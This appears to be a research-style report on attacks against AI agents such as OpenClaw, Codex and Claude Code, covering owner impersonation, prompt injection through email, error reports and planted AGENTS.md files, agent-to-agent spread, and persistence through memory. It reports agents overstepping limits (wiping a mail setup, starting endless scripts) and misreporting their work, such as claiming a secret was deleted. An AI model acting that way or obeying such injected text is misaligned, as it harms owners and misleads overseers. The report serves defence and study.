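A researcher impersonated the agent's owner by changing a Discord display name to match the owner's. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and personality, and gave the researcher administrative access. The code in OpenClaw's channel adapters had a similar flaw because it identified people by details that can change.

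In another case, an agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number contained in an email, but it disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the whole email.

In other cases the agents did damage that no outsider had planned. One agent, Ash, posted an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When a researcher asked it to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts that would never stop and reported that the set-up was complete. When a researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret, it wiped its mail set-up because it had no tool for deleting a single message. Ash reported the secret deleted, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software.

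A reliable identity check would have stopped the impostor but not the endless scripts, because the owner could have made the same innocent request and got the same result. Limits on what the agent can start or delete would help in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that the agents resisted. An agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, forge an email's sender or edit stored messages. In another attempt, someone emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the sender said had been stolen.

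The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. *ClawSafety* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, also distinguishes the types of failure that open-ended testing finds from the rates that controlled tests measure. The team didn't document every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The team also went against OpenClaw's advice by letting non-owners talk directly to agents with unrestricted shells. The impersonation, the rulebook and the leaked Social Security number all involved agents running Kimi K2.5, so the study provides less evidence about how easily someone could take over the two Claude agents.

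### Plausible requests from strangers

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) covers a more ordinary setup, an OpenClaw agent that manages a company inbox. The security firm filled the inbox with mock cloud keys, customer records and routine mail. One part of the agent read each email and planned a response, and another carried out the plan with a browser, a shell and Google's office tools. The firm used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. The general set covered only productivity, while the strict set also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders.

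| Email from the attacker | With general instructions | With strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The team lead, "Dan", needs access to a test system during an emergency | Sent cloud keys, database passwords and SSH credentials | Same |
| A colleague working from home needs this week's customer export | Sent details of 247 customers | Same |
| A link offers a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered made-up details before recognising the fraud | Refused at once |
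| A timesheet app asks for access to the Google account | Inspected the request and stopped before granting access | Same |

The agent was good at spotting suspicious links and login pages but too trusting of colleagues. Dan's email came from an outside Gmail address, a situation the strict instructions specifically covered. In its reasoning afterwards, the agent acknowledged that it had broken the rule.

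Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from indirect prompt injection. The emails still fit the usual definition of prompt injection, because neither sender had any authority over the agent, but they contained no hidden text or odd commands for a filter to detect. Whether "please send me the customer export" is an attack depends on who wrote it, so software has to verify the sender before the agent acts.

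The first fix Varonis lists is a written safety section in the agent's instructions, although the firm describes the fixes that worked as architectural. That section helped with the gift card but didn't stop the agent from sending out the mock credentials and customer records in the first two tests. The firm's other proposals are stronger because software can enforce them. One would require human approval before the agent first writes to an address. An incoming email shouldn't count as previous contact, or an attacker could satisfy the rule by writing first. Another would give the agent less access to company data when an outsider's email started the task. In the first test, that would have helped only if the company had also kept credentials out of the mailbox.

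The tests show that a polite request can be enough. Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the success rate is unknown.

### From one agent to another

Colleagues trust mail from the agent's account, and their agents may too. In the rulebook case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent manipulative emails meant to make that agent shut down. Ash also gave the link to a third agent, though nobody had told it to.

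Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of this kind of spread in *AgentWorm*. They tested unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network, with five models, three routes of attack and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded if one agent's message led another to store the attacker's instructions, act on them in new sessions and pass them on. That happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. When the instructions arrived through a malicious skill, the rate was 82%, and none of the five models reliably resisted. The instructions travelled through chains of up to five agents. The chains weakened mostly where models had to repeat the text themselves, because the models changed its wording. An adapted version spread about as well on Hermes Agent.

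Such an attack grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. At a 63% success rate, reaching two others is enough, since 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. That rate is an average, and success varies widely between models and routes, so the attack could spread quickly through one group of agents and die out in another. The agents must also read each other's messages. The attack can't spread this way through an OpenClaw agent that talks only to its owner, and by default the agent takes part only in group chats that the owner has listed. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely in the tests, but few owners whose configurations the team could examine had turned on effective controls.

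OpenAI has found the same behaviour with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. On 25 September, the company disclosed that agents in simulations had copied injected instructions into their own emails and files, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against the behaviour.

There appears to be no confirmed case outside a laboratory of an attacker's instructions spreading from agent to agent. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) relays the nearest case from Reuters, in which OpenAI's own agents left notes for one another on a public wiki without any outsider directing them. Ordinary installations already have everything the attack needs, so the absence of cases is probably due more to how few agents talk to each other than to any barrier.

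### What survives a restart

Persistence is an attacker's ability to keep influencing an agent after the conversation or process that let them in has ended. In an ordinary intrusion, an attacker might persist by installing a hidden program. An agent also acts on stored text, so an attacker can persist by adding a sentence to a file the agent will read later.

| What the attacker changes | When it takes effect again | Example |
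|---|---|---|
| Memory | Whenever the agent loads or searches it | The link to the editable rulebook |
| Scheduled instructions | At the next timer | The tasks HiddenLayer added to HEARTBEAT.md |
| Settings | At once, until someone restores them | The approvals that the one-click attack turned off |
| Instruction files | Whenever the agent starts in that folder | The AGENTS.md file found in October 2026 |
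| A local model's template | In every conversation with that model | The NemoClaw flaw of August 2026 |

Memory is hard to clean because a false note can look like a true one. MITRE found in February 2026 that OpenClaw stored web pages, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Suppose a stranger's email says that the owner's accountant has a new address, and the agent saves it. Two months later, the owner asks the agent to send the accountant some tax papers. The agent follows the request but sends the papers to the attacker. The saved note contains no command, so a search for suspicious instructions wouldn't find it.

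Memory that persists between sessions weakens defences that apply to one session at a time. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a session that processes no untrusted input may handle private data and send messages. But if that session loads a memory file that an earlier session wrote after reading a stranger's email, it is processing untrusted input.

An agent's settings matter because the agent can change them. Shapira and colleagues note that an OpenClaw agent can edit its operating instructions as well as its memory. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* lists tampering with the configuration as a threat, names file permissions as the only current protection, and rates the remaining risk as medium because the attacker needs local access. That rating looks too low for an agent with an unsandboxed shell, because the agent already has local access and anyone whose instructions it follows can use that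 access. The page recommends checking the configuration for unexpected changes and logging every change, which would also make recovery easier.

### The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read instruction files, often named AGENTS.md, from the folder in which they start. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Claude Code has also done so since September if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, its own equivalent. The developer or a colleague normally writes the file, so it makes sense for the agent to follow it.

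Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports an exception, which the firm disclosed on 22 October. A coding agent on a customer's machine tried to install a known malicious package, following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The firm's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The file looked like engineering guidelines, and nobody knows how it got there. One possible route is a web page, which the researchers showed can save a file to that folder under a chosen name without a click.

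In Forever Security's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). For Claude Code, the figure was about half, according to rulestack (2026) in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. About half of the firm's customers had run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, so the set-up is not rare. The firm sells monitoring for agents, as Cornelißen points out, and it found the file on only one machine. But the file was a real attack that somebody had prepared for use, unlike most other examples of planted instructions.

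Closing the conversation doesn't remove the file, so the next agent to start in that folder reads it again. OpenAI and Anthropic could have their agents ignore instruction files in folders that browsers write to, or show the user each new file before following it. Forever Security concedes too much when it argues that the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. Until the companies make one of these changes, the simplest protection is to start agents only in project folders.

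### The NemoClaw flaw

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for OpenClaw, can use a model on the owner's own computer through a program called Ollama. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes how an attacker could reach the model without entering the sandbox. Ollama ran outside the sandbox and had no login. To let the sandbox connect to Ollama, NemoClaw made it reachable from the whole network, and this turned off one of Ollama's protections against web pages. A malicious page could then send commands to Ollama through the owner's browser if the owner visited it.

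The attacker could then change the model's template, which combines the system prompt and the conversation into the single text that the model receives. The altered template added the attacker's sentence to every system prompt. OpenClaw still sent the correct prompt and could not detect the addition. Starting a new conversation didn't help, because the same template applied there too. In the demonstration, the sentence only made the agent include a harmless marker in its answers, but the attacker could have used it to instruct the agent to recommend the attacker's software.

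eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) gives a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and dates the patch to 25 August. The flaw affected Linux versions up to 0.0.25, and the attack worked only where the agent used a local model through Ollama. Updating closes the way in. It presumably doesn't repair a template that someone has already changed, so an owner who suspects an attack should also install a fresh copy of the model.

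### Recovering from a compromise

An owner who finds strange instructions in a chat may delete the chat and carry on. That removes one copy of the attacker's text and leaves any changes to memory, timers, settings, instruction files and the model. The owner also can't rely on the agent to clean up after itself. Ash reported a secret deleted while it was still in the mailbox, and a compromised agent may still be following the attacker. The order of the work matters:

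1. **Isolate the agent.** The owner stops the gateway and disconnects the machine, so that the attacker can't give new orders or send more messages. A copy of the disk and the logs will help later to establish what happened.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The owner does this from a device that the agent has never used. Email comes first, because anyone who can read it may be able to reset the other passwords. The owner also has to remove linked devices, app permissions, mail-forwarding rules and any keys the attacker created. If the agent were still running, the attacker could steal the replacements.
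3. **Rebuild.** The owner reinstalls the operating system, OpenClaw and any local model from their original sources. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as having broad control over its host, so after a compromise outside a sandbox there is little on the machine that the owner can still trust. Memory, skills and scheduled jobs should come from a backup that predates the attack, or the owner should read them before restoring them.
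4. **Review sent messages.** The mail and chat providers' own records are better evidence than the agent's summary, although an attacker may have deleted messages there too. The owner warns everyone who received a false message, including people whose agents may have read it.

The steps can overlap if several people are available, and some warnings shouldn't wait. For example, a colleague who has received a false payment request needs to know it's false before paying.

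The owner of a compromised agent can undo only some of the damage. In Varonis' first two tests, the company could revoke the cloud keys that the agent sent to "Dan", but it could not retrieve the names, phone numbers and contract dates of 247 customers. Deleted files can be restored only if a backup exists, and a payment may be impossible to recover. People who had read Ash's fabricated warning could only be told afterwards that it was false.

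## Which deployments are exposed

How bad a compromise can get depends largely on where the agent runs and what its owner has connected to it. The two tables below compare seven common deployments. In one of these, the managed container, a provider such as OpenAI or Google runs the agent on its own computers, and the customer sets it up through a web page.

Both tables are for deployments with default settings, up-to-date software and an owner who has connected the accounts the agent needs. The entries in the second table are judgements, since there appear to be no public counts of compromises by type of deployment.

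| Deployment | Who can put text in front of the agent | What the agent can use | What contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal laptop | Anyone who emails the owner or writes a page the agent reads | The owner's files, saved logins and messages | Almost nothing |
| Dedicated home machine | The same people | Connected accounts and the home network | The separate machine, for files only |
| Rented server | The same people, and anyone online if the control page is open | Connected accounts and the server itself | The separate machine and the gateway's login |
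| Managed container | The same people, and anyone who can edit the agent | Connected accounts and company data | The provider's container and account permissions |
| Agent shared by a team or group chat | Every member, and outsiders whose text it reads | Everything any member has connected | Nothing between members |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Anyone who writes code, bug reports or web pages it reads | Source code, cloud keys and the developer's accounts | Permission rules, sometimes with a model as reviewer |
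| Agent in a build pipeline | On a public project, anyone who can file a bug report | The pipeline's token, and sometimes publishing secrets | Usually a temporary machine, and the token's limits |

| Deployment | Most likely serious failure | Worst credible failure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal laptop | An injected email leaks private mail or files | An attacker runs any command and takes over the owner's accounts | Hard: rebuild the machine and replace every credential |
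| Dedicated home machine | An injected email leaks private mail | An attacker takes over the accounts and reaches other devices at home | Easy for the machine, hard for the accounts |
| Rented server | An outsider gets in through an open control page and steals keys | An attacker controls the agent and its accounts unnoticed for months | Easy for the server, hard for the accounts |
| Managed container | An agent with broad permissions sends out company data | An attacker with one account takes over many agents | Mixed: no machine to rebuild, but the customer depends on the provider's logs |
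| Agent shared by a team or group chat | One member obtains another's private data | An outsider uses the whole team's access and deceives its contacts | Hard: several people's accounts and conversations |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | A stranger's code steals the developer's keys | An attacker enters the company's cloud and alters its software | Hard: the whole company may have to investigate |
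| Agent in a build pipeline | An injected bug report leaks the pipeline's token | A tampered release reaches the project's users | Hardest: the users have to clean their own machines |

An agent in a public project's build pipeline is exposed because a stranger can both start the job and supply the text the agent reads. Claude Code's GitHub integration uses a token tied to its own GitHub app unless the developer supplies another. The security firm GMO Flatt Security warns that an attacker could exploit this token's powerful default permissions through indirect prompt injection. The pipeline holds no personal mail and its machine usually lasts for only one job, but deleting the machine doesn't recall a release that has already been published, such as the tampered version of Cline.

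Bug reports can be an effective way to attack coding agents. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who made 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real open-source projects. 79% of the attacks on coding agents succeeded, but the rate could be quite different on other projects because the variants came from only six issues.

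A rented server can be worth attacking even if it holds nothing private. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on AI systems open to the internet, including LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to model providers. The attackers collected credentials, set up lasting access and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. LiteLLM isn't an agent, but an OpenClaw gateway holds similar keys, and scans have found thousands of OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet.

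In a shared OpenClaw agent, sandboxing one member's chat doesn't make it private. OpenClaw by default limits which other conversations a sandboxed session can look up, but agents outside the sandbox can still read that session's transcript.

### Fake error reports

Developers use Sentry, an error-tracking service, to learn when their websites and apps crash. Each site's code includes a key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports. The key is public by design and can only submit reports, not read them.

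In June 2026 the security firm Tenet showed that an attacker can use fake error reports to attack a coding agent. Its researchers sent the error-tracking service Sentry reports containing a command presented as Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server and ran the command with the developer's permissions. An attacker could use this to steal cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

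According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), more than 100 agents acted on the fake bug reports, including agents used by a Fortune 500 company and by independent developers. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a success rate of 85% across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Agents ran the injected command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

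Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys could be used to submit a fake report. That count includes organisations whether or not they let a coding agent read their reports and run commands. The 100 agents are better evidence of exposure, because each had the necessary connections and acted on a fake report. The 85% rate combines several products, so it doesn't measure any one model's resistance.

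Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix its cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Sentry's position has some merit, because any visitor's browser must be able to send a report, and the service can't easily tell a real crash from an invented one. But Sentry could do more to keep a stranger's text from looking like its own advice. OpenClaw made a similar change for contact names.

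A developer could limit the damage from the attack by having the agent investigate errors in a sandbox that contains the source code but no cloud keys and has no general network access. The agent might still run the stranger's command, but there would be little to steal and nowhere to send it. Tenet's conclusion that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent while it runs is therefore too narrow, and it suits the firm's business, which is selling security for agents.

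### A repository without malicious code

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, tested a more familiar situation, in which a developer downloads a project from GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) examines whether an attacker who controls only the project could run commands on the developer's machine.

Claude Code installed the project and hit an error. The error message named a setup step, as such messages often do, and Claude Code ran it. The setup step fetched a command from an attacker-controlled source outside the project and ran it. This gave the attacker an interactive shell under the developer's account, with access to any keys stored in the environment. The developer saw two lines of output reporting a normal setup.

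The harmful command was never in the project's files, so the attacker could replace it at any time without visibly changing the project. However, one script fetched text from the internet and ran it as a command, which a careful reviewer would question even without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they describe every file as passing review.

A developer who followed the project's instructions by hand would have run the same setup step. The agent makes the attack easier because the developer no longer has to read the error, find the fix and decide to run it, so has fewer chances to become suspicious. The demonstration shows the attack can work on Claude Code, but Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate.

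One recommendation is that agents show what a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This would help a developer who reads the display, but an attacker could serve harmless text during the preview and the malicious command afterwards. To prevent this, the software would have to run exactly the text it had shown. Opening unfamiliar projects in a sandbox without credentials is simpler, and it limits the damage whether a person or an agent runs the setup.

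### Hidden text in a code review

An attacker can also misuse a developer's permissions without running any command on the developer's machine. Manifold Security published an example on 21 July 2026 involving Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing projects.

An attacker proposes a small code change whose ordinary-looking description also contains text that the browser doesn't display. The human reviewer doesn't see this text, but the reviewer's coding agent reads it. In a demonstration by Manifold, described in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), the text led the agent to use the reviewer's permissions to open a different project and leak its wiki. The text also included an instruction to hide these actions from the reviewer.

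Microsoft had already built a safeguard against injected text, but *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that the safeguard didn't cover this route. Extending it to this route would be worthwhile but wouldn't guarantee that the model would ignore the injected text.

The agent was a confused deputy, meaning it used the reviewer's permissions on the attacker's behalf. The reviewer could open both projects, so Azure DevOps allowed the agent's requests, and a sandbox on the reviewer's laptop would not have stopped the leak. A token limited to the project under review would have stopped it. The attacker must be able to propose a change. On a company's private project, only colleagues, contractors and people using one of their accounts can do that, a much smaller group than the people who can send a fake error report.

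### Hosted agent builders

A company that doesn't want to maintain its own machines can build agents on a provider's platform. The provider installs updates and isolates the agents, and no commands run on employees' laptops. Two findings from July 2026 show what an attacker might target instead.

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers used a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the tool that OpenAI's customers use to build agents, where an attacker could have used one phishing link to create malicious agents.

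In both cases the attacker gets in through the customer's accounts and permissions. Anyone who can change an agent's instructions can redirect everything the agent can do, even though edit permission may look minor enough to give to an intern who writes those instructions. OpenClaw's maintainers likewise treat anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator. A company using a hosted builder should grant edit permission just as sparingly, and keep agents with access to valuable data in separate projects.

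The customer also depends on the provider to keep other customers out. daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* describes a flaw in an agent that Microsoft hosts for managing cloud systems. Anyone with a Microsoft work account at one organisation could listen to the agent's live activity at another, because the service checked that the login was genuine but not that it belonged to the customer. An eavesdropper received the users' requests, the commands the agent ran and any credentials they contained, and the victim had no record of it.

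A customer can't find or repair a flaw in a hosted service, and without a record it can't tell which credentials to replace. But the provider can fix the service for every customer at once, while each OpenClaw owner has to install an update. Managed hosting is probably better for a company that would otherwise neglect its updates, as long as someone looks after the accounts.

### Does a separate machine make an agent safe?

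Many owners protect their own files by running OpenClaw on a spare computer or a rented server. An attacker who runs a command on that machine can't open the tax records on the owner's laptop, and the owner can erase the machine without losing anything else.

The protection doesn't extend to accounts, such as an inbox that receives password-reset messages. In a larger example, Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that Tenet's later research used organisations' own agents to reroute their email and web traffic, which opened a path around the firewall. The agents used access the organisations had already granted. Tenet estimates that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, though it sells protection.

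An owner can also reconnect the two computers without realising the risk. OpenClaw lets a gateway run commands on paired devices, which it calls nodes. If the owner pairs the laptop so that the agent can fetch a document from it, OpenClaw treats commands from the gateway as the owner's own, and by default the laptop runs them without approval. An attacker who controls the agent on the spare computer may therefore be able to run commands on the laptop.

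OpenClaw also approves some new devices automatically, after the gateway logs in to them over SSH and checks their identity. This is a sound way to confirm whose device it is, but it works only if the gateway's machine can already log in to the device without anyone typing a password. An attacker with a shell on the gateway's machine could probably log in the same way.

Running an agent on a separate machine is much more useful if the agent also has separate accounts. The owner could give the agent its own email address, forward only the messages it needs, and avoid pairing their laptop with it. An attacker who took over the agent could then steal the forwarded messages and misuse the machine, but couldn't reset the owner's bank password.

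### Is an agent safe if nobody else can message it?

A list of permitted users doesn't stop indirect injection. Coding agents, for example, usually take requests only from the developer, yet Tenet and 0DIN both got them to run a stranger's commands.

Even a careful developer who has an agent inspect a library before installing it can expose the agent to attack, because the agent can run commands and is reading text written by the library's author. The AI Now Institute's attack required only that a user ask Claude Code or Codex to assess an outside library's code, a use that AI companies advertise. The models tested included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

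The text can also arrive without passing through the internet. Manifold found an attack that works when somebody copies a project folder from a zip file, a shared drive or a USB stick, but not when they download the project from its web address in the usual way. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had fixed the flaw by the time Manifold published, although another attack still worked on Claude Code. Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable.

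The planted AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder reached an agent in much the same way, as a file on the user's own disk. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions in Downloads folders on Forever Security customers' machines.

An agent can also give outsiders a way to reach other software on the machine. Many programs trust connections from the same computer, as early versions of OpenClaw's gateway did. A web page can't normally send commands to these programs, but it can contain text intended to make the agent send them. In a report on AutoGen Studio, a tool for building experimental agents, Microsoft warns that "localhost stops being a trust boundary" (localhost is the computer's name for itself) once an agent can both browse the web and reach such programs.

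An owner can check whether only permitted users can influence an agent by listing what it read in the past week and who could have written each item. If it read only the owner's own notes, strangers have little chance of injecting anything. If it read an inbox, web search results or somebody else's code, the permitted users are only a small part of the people who can influence it.

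## Ranking the failure modes

An owner who can't block every route into an agent at once has to decide which to block first. OpenClaw's maintainers, MITRE and OWASP have all published relevant material, but they rank different things and their orders differ.

### OpenClaw's own risk matrix

OpenClaw's threat model gives 13 threats a likelihood and an impact, and combines the two into a risk level.

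| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | High | Critical | Critical |
| Malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical |
| Credential harvesting by a skill | Medium | Critical | Critical |
| Unauthorised command execution | Medium | Critical | High |
| Indirect prompt injection | High | High | High |
| Bypass of command approval | Medium | High | High |
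| Theft of stored tokens | Medium | High | High |
| Data theft through web requests | Medium | High | High |
| Running up costs or exhausting the machine | High | Medium | High |
| Getting a bad skill past ClawHub's checks | High | Medium | Medium |
| Interception of a pairing code | Low | High | Medium |
| Impersonation of a permitted sender | Low | High | Medium |
| Malicious update to a popular skill | Low | High | Medium |

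The risk levels don't follow consistently from the scores. Medium likelihood and critical impact are rated "critical" for credential harvesting but only "high" for command execution. High likelihood and medium impact are rated "high" for running up costs but "medium" for getting a skill past the checks. The threat model's detailed entries also differ from its matrix. They list command execution as "critical" and a malicious skill update as "high".

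Under the project's written rule for these levels, in a change titled *docs: add security & trust documentation*, medium likelihood with critical impact should be rated "high", and full system compromise should be rated "critical". By that rule, credential harvesting would drop to "high" unless it amounts to full compromise, and command execution outside a sandbox would arguably rise to "critical".

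Some of the scores are more doubtful than the arithmetic. The threat model describes command execution as an injection combined with a bypass of the approval step, which may be why its likelihood is only medium. A default installation has no approval step, so command execution there is about as likely as a successful injection, and the matrix rates injection as highly likely.

The matrix also ranks direct injection above indirect injection, which looks backwards for a personal agent with default settings. The pairing check stops most direct attempts by strangers but no indirect ones, and either kind of injection can lead to the same shell command. Direct injection should rank higher only where strangers, or colleagues who don't trust each other, can message the agent.

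The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* rates exposure of the model provider's key as "critical", whereas OpenClaw's own matrix rates all theft of stored tokens as "high". A thief with only that key can do no more than run up the owner's bill, so OpenClaw's lower rating seems more accurate.

### What 470 advisories can and can't show

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw in a product, usually with a severity rating and a fix. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, classified 470 advisories about OpenClaw by the component that contained the flaw and the stage of an attack where it would be useful. They also looked for shared causes by reading the code changes that fixed selected flaws.

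The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 between 31 January and 16 February 2026. Another 150 had appeared by the end of February, while developers were still fixing the earlier ones, and 247 more came between March and 15 April.

| Component | February snapshot (190) | April total (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 |
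| Tool dispatch, which passes calls to tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Skill and plugin distribution | 7 | 28 |
| Model context | 5 | 11 |
| Operating system, model provider and agent-to-agent messages | 0 | 6 |

The gateway leads in both the number and severity of advisories, with seven critical and 47 high-severity. This is good evidence that its code needed work, but it doesn't show that an owner is ten times as likely to lose data through the gateway as through injected text, because OpenClaw's reporting policy limits what can become an advisory.

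OpenClaw's *Trust model* excludes reports of prompt injection alone. It also excludes claims that assume hostile users on one shared gateway, so the most likely serious failure of a shared agent produces no advisories. OpenClaw's policy also excludes public internet exposure and malicious behaviour by a plugin that the owner chose to install. Criminals could steal from many owners through any of these routes without increasing the number of advisories.

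Advisories do cover prompt injection when it crosses a boundary that the maintainers recognise, but often under another heading. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a list of settings that the model was not supposed to change. Developers maintained the list by hand and did not keep it up to date as they added settings. An injected model with access to the gateway tool could therefore make lasting changes to how commands ran or where credentials went. In a count by component, this would probably appear as a gateway flaw, although the attack could start with an email.

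The counts also depend on where researchers look. Command policy had the most advisories in the February snapshot but was third by April because people had found more flaws elsewhere, not because OpenClaw had become safer at judging commands.

Adding up severity ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Suwansathit and colleagues traced one route to complete control of a machine through flaws that had been rated only moderate or high by the people who found them. A tool call could make OpenClaw connect to an attacker's server, which then received the gateway's token. Anyone with the token could add programs to the list of approved commands. Ranking each flaw separately would have missed the takeover.

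### MITRE's labels and OWASP's lists

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for an attack technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In its February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE labelled prompt injection, credential harvesting and data destruction "demonstrated", and supply chain compromise and data theft through an agent's tools "realized". The labels reflect attackers' use of each technique anywhere, not only against OpenClaw. The poisoned skill among MITRE's own cases was a researcher's demonstration.

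A label shows whether an attack has happened, but not how often it happens or how much damage it does. Labels also go out of date quickly, so the February ones are best read as a record of what MITRE knew then. Cline's injected bug-sorting agent and the theft of OpenClaw files that Hudson Rock reported both came to light in the month of MITRE's investigation. By MITRE's definitions, they would justify "realized" for prompt injection and for taking credentials from an agent's configuration. MITRE has since started updating its catalogue monthly, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that more than 20 case studies were added during the project that ended in April.

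OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications reflects expert opinion. In their announcement of the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues credit hundreds of contributors and a review board, but give no scores for likelihood or harm. Agent goal hijacking comes first, followed by tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain attacks and unexpected code execution. The announcement cites an incident or demonstration for six of the ten risks, but none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of people's trust.

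The list appeared on 9 December 2025, when OpenClaw was about two weeks old. Since then, ClawHavoc and later campaigns have made supply chain attacks the best-documented danger to OpenClaw users, which is a reason to rank them higher than fourth. The evidence that attacks can spread between agents has also improved, but it still comes from laboratory experiments.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models was its first to combine practitioners' votes with incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which it could classify 6,639, and gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Prompt injection stayed first because of the votes, while supply chain risks fell from third to fourth.

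OWASP attributes the shortage of recorded injections to successful defence, but the shortage may also reflect how flaws are recorded. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which will contain few injections if developers, like OpenClaw's, don't treat injection alone as a flaw. Missing records would make injection look less dangerous to owners than it is.

Votes and incidents matched more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, concludes that companies should start by restricting what a fooled agent can reach. This is sound advice whichever attack route ranks first, because it limits the damage from all of them.

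### Three defensible orderings

**Prompt injection ranks first** because the attacker doesn't need a software flaw, an account or a mistake by the owner. If the job involves email, the owner can remove the exposure only by stopping the agent from reading it. Injection can also start other kinds of attack, as it did at Cline. No update will end prompt injection, whereas developers can repair a gateway.

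Ranking prompt injection first relies partly on what attackers could do, because the evidence of actual harm is weak. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal taking over someone's personal OpenClaw agent with an email. Newer models also resist most known attacks, although refined attacks still get through.

**Supply chain attacks rank first** because criminals have already used malicious skills on a large scale, and the code in a skill or package doesn't have to fool a model. In some cases it doesn't have to pass through the agent's tools either. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill called yahoofinance that had no finance functions and supposedly needed a helper program. Its purpose was to have the agent pass the installation instructions to the owner, who would then run the program personally. OpenClaw's command policy therefore did not apply, and a sandbox around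 the agent would not have confined the program.

However, an owner can choose not to install skills from strangers, and most skills are harmless. Other people can also inspect a public skill and report it, while an email sent to a single agent gets no such scrutiny. This ranking is therefore best supported for people who install new components often.

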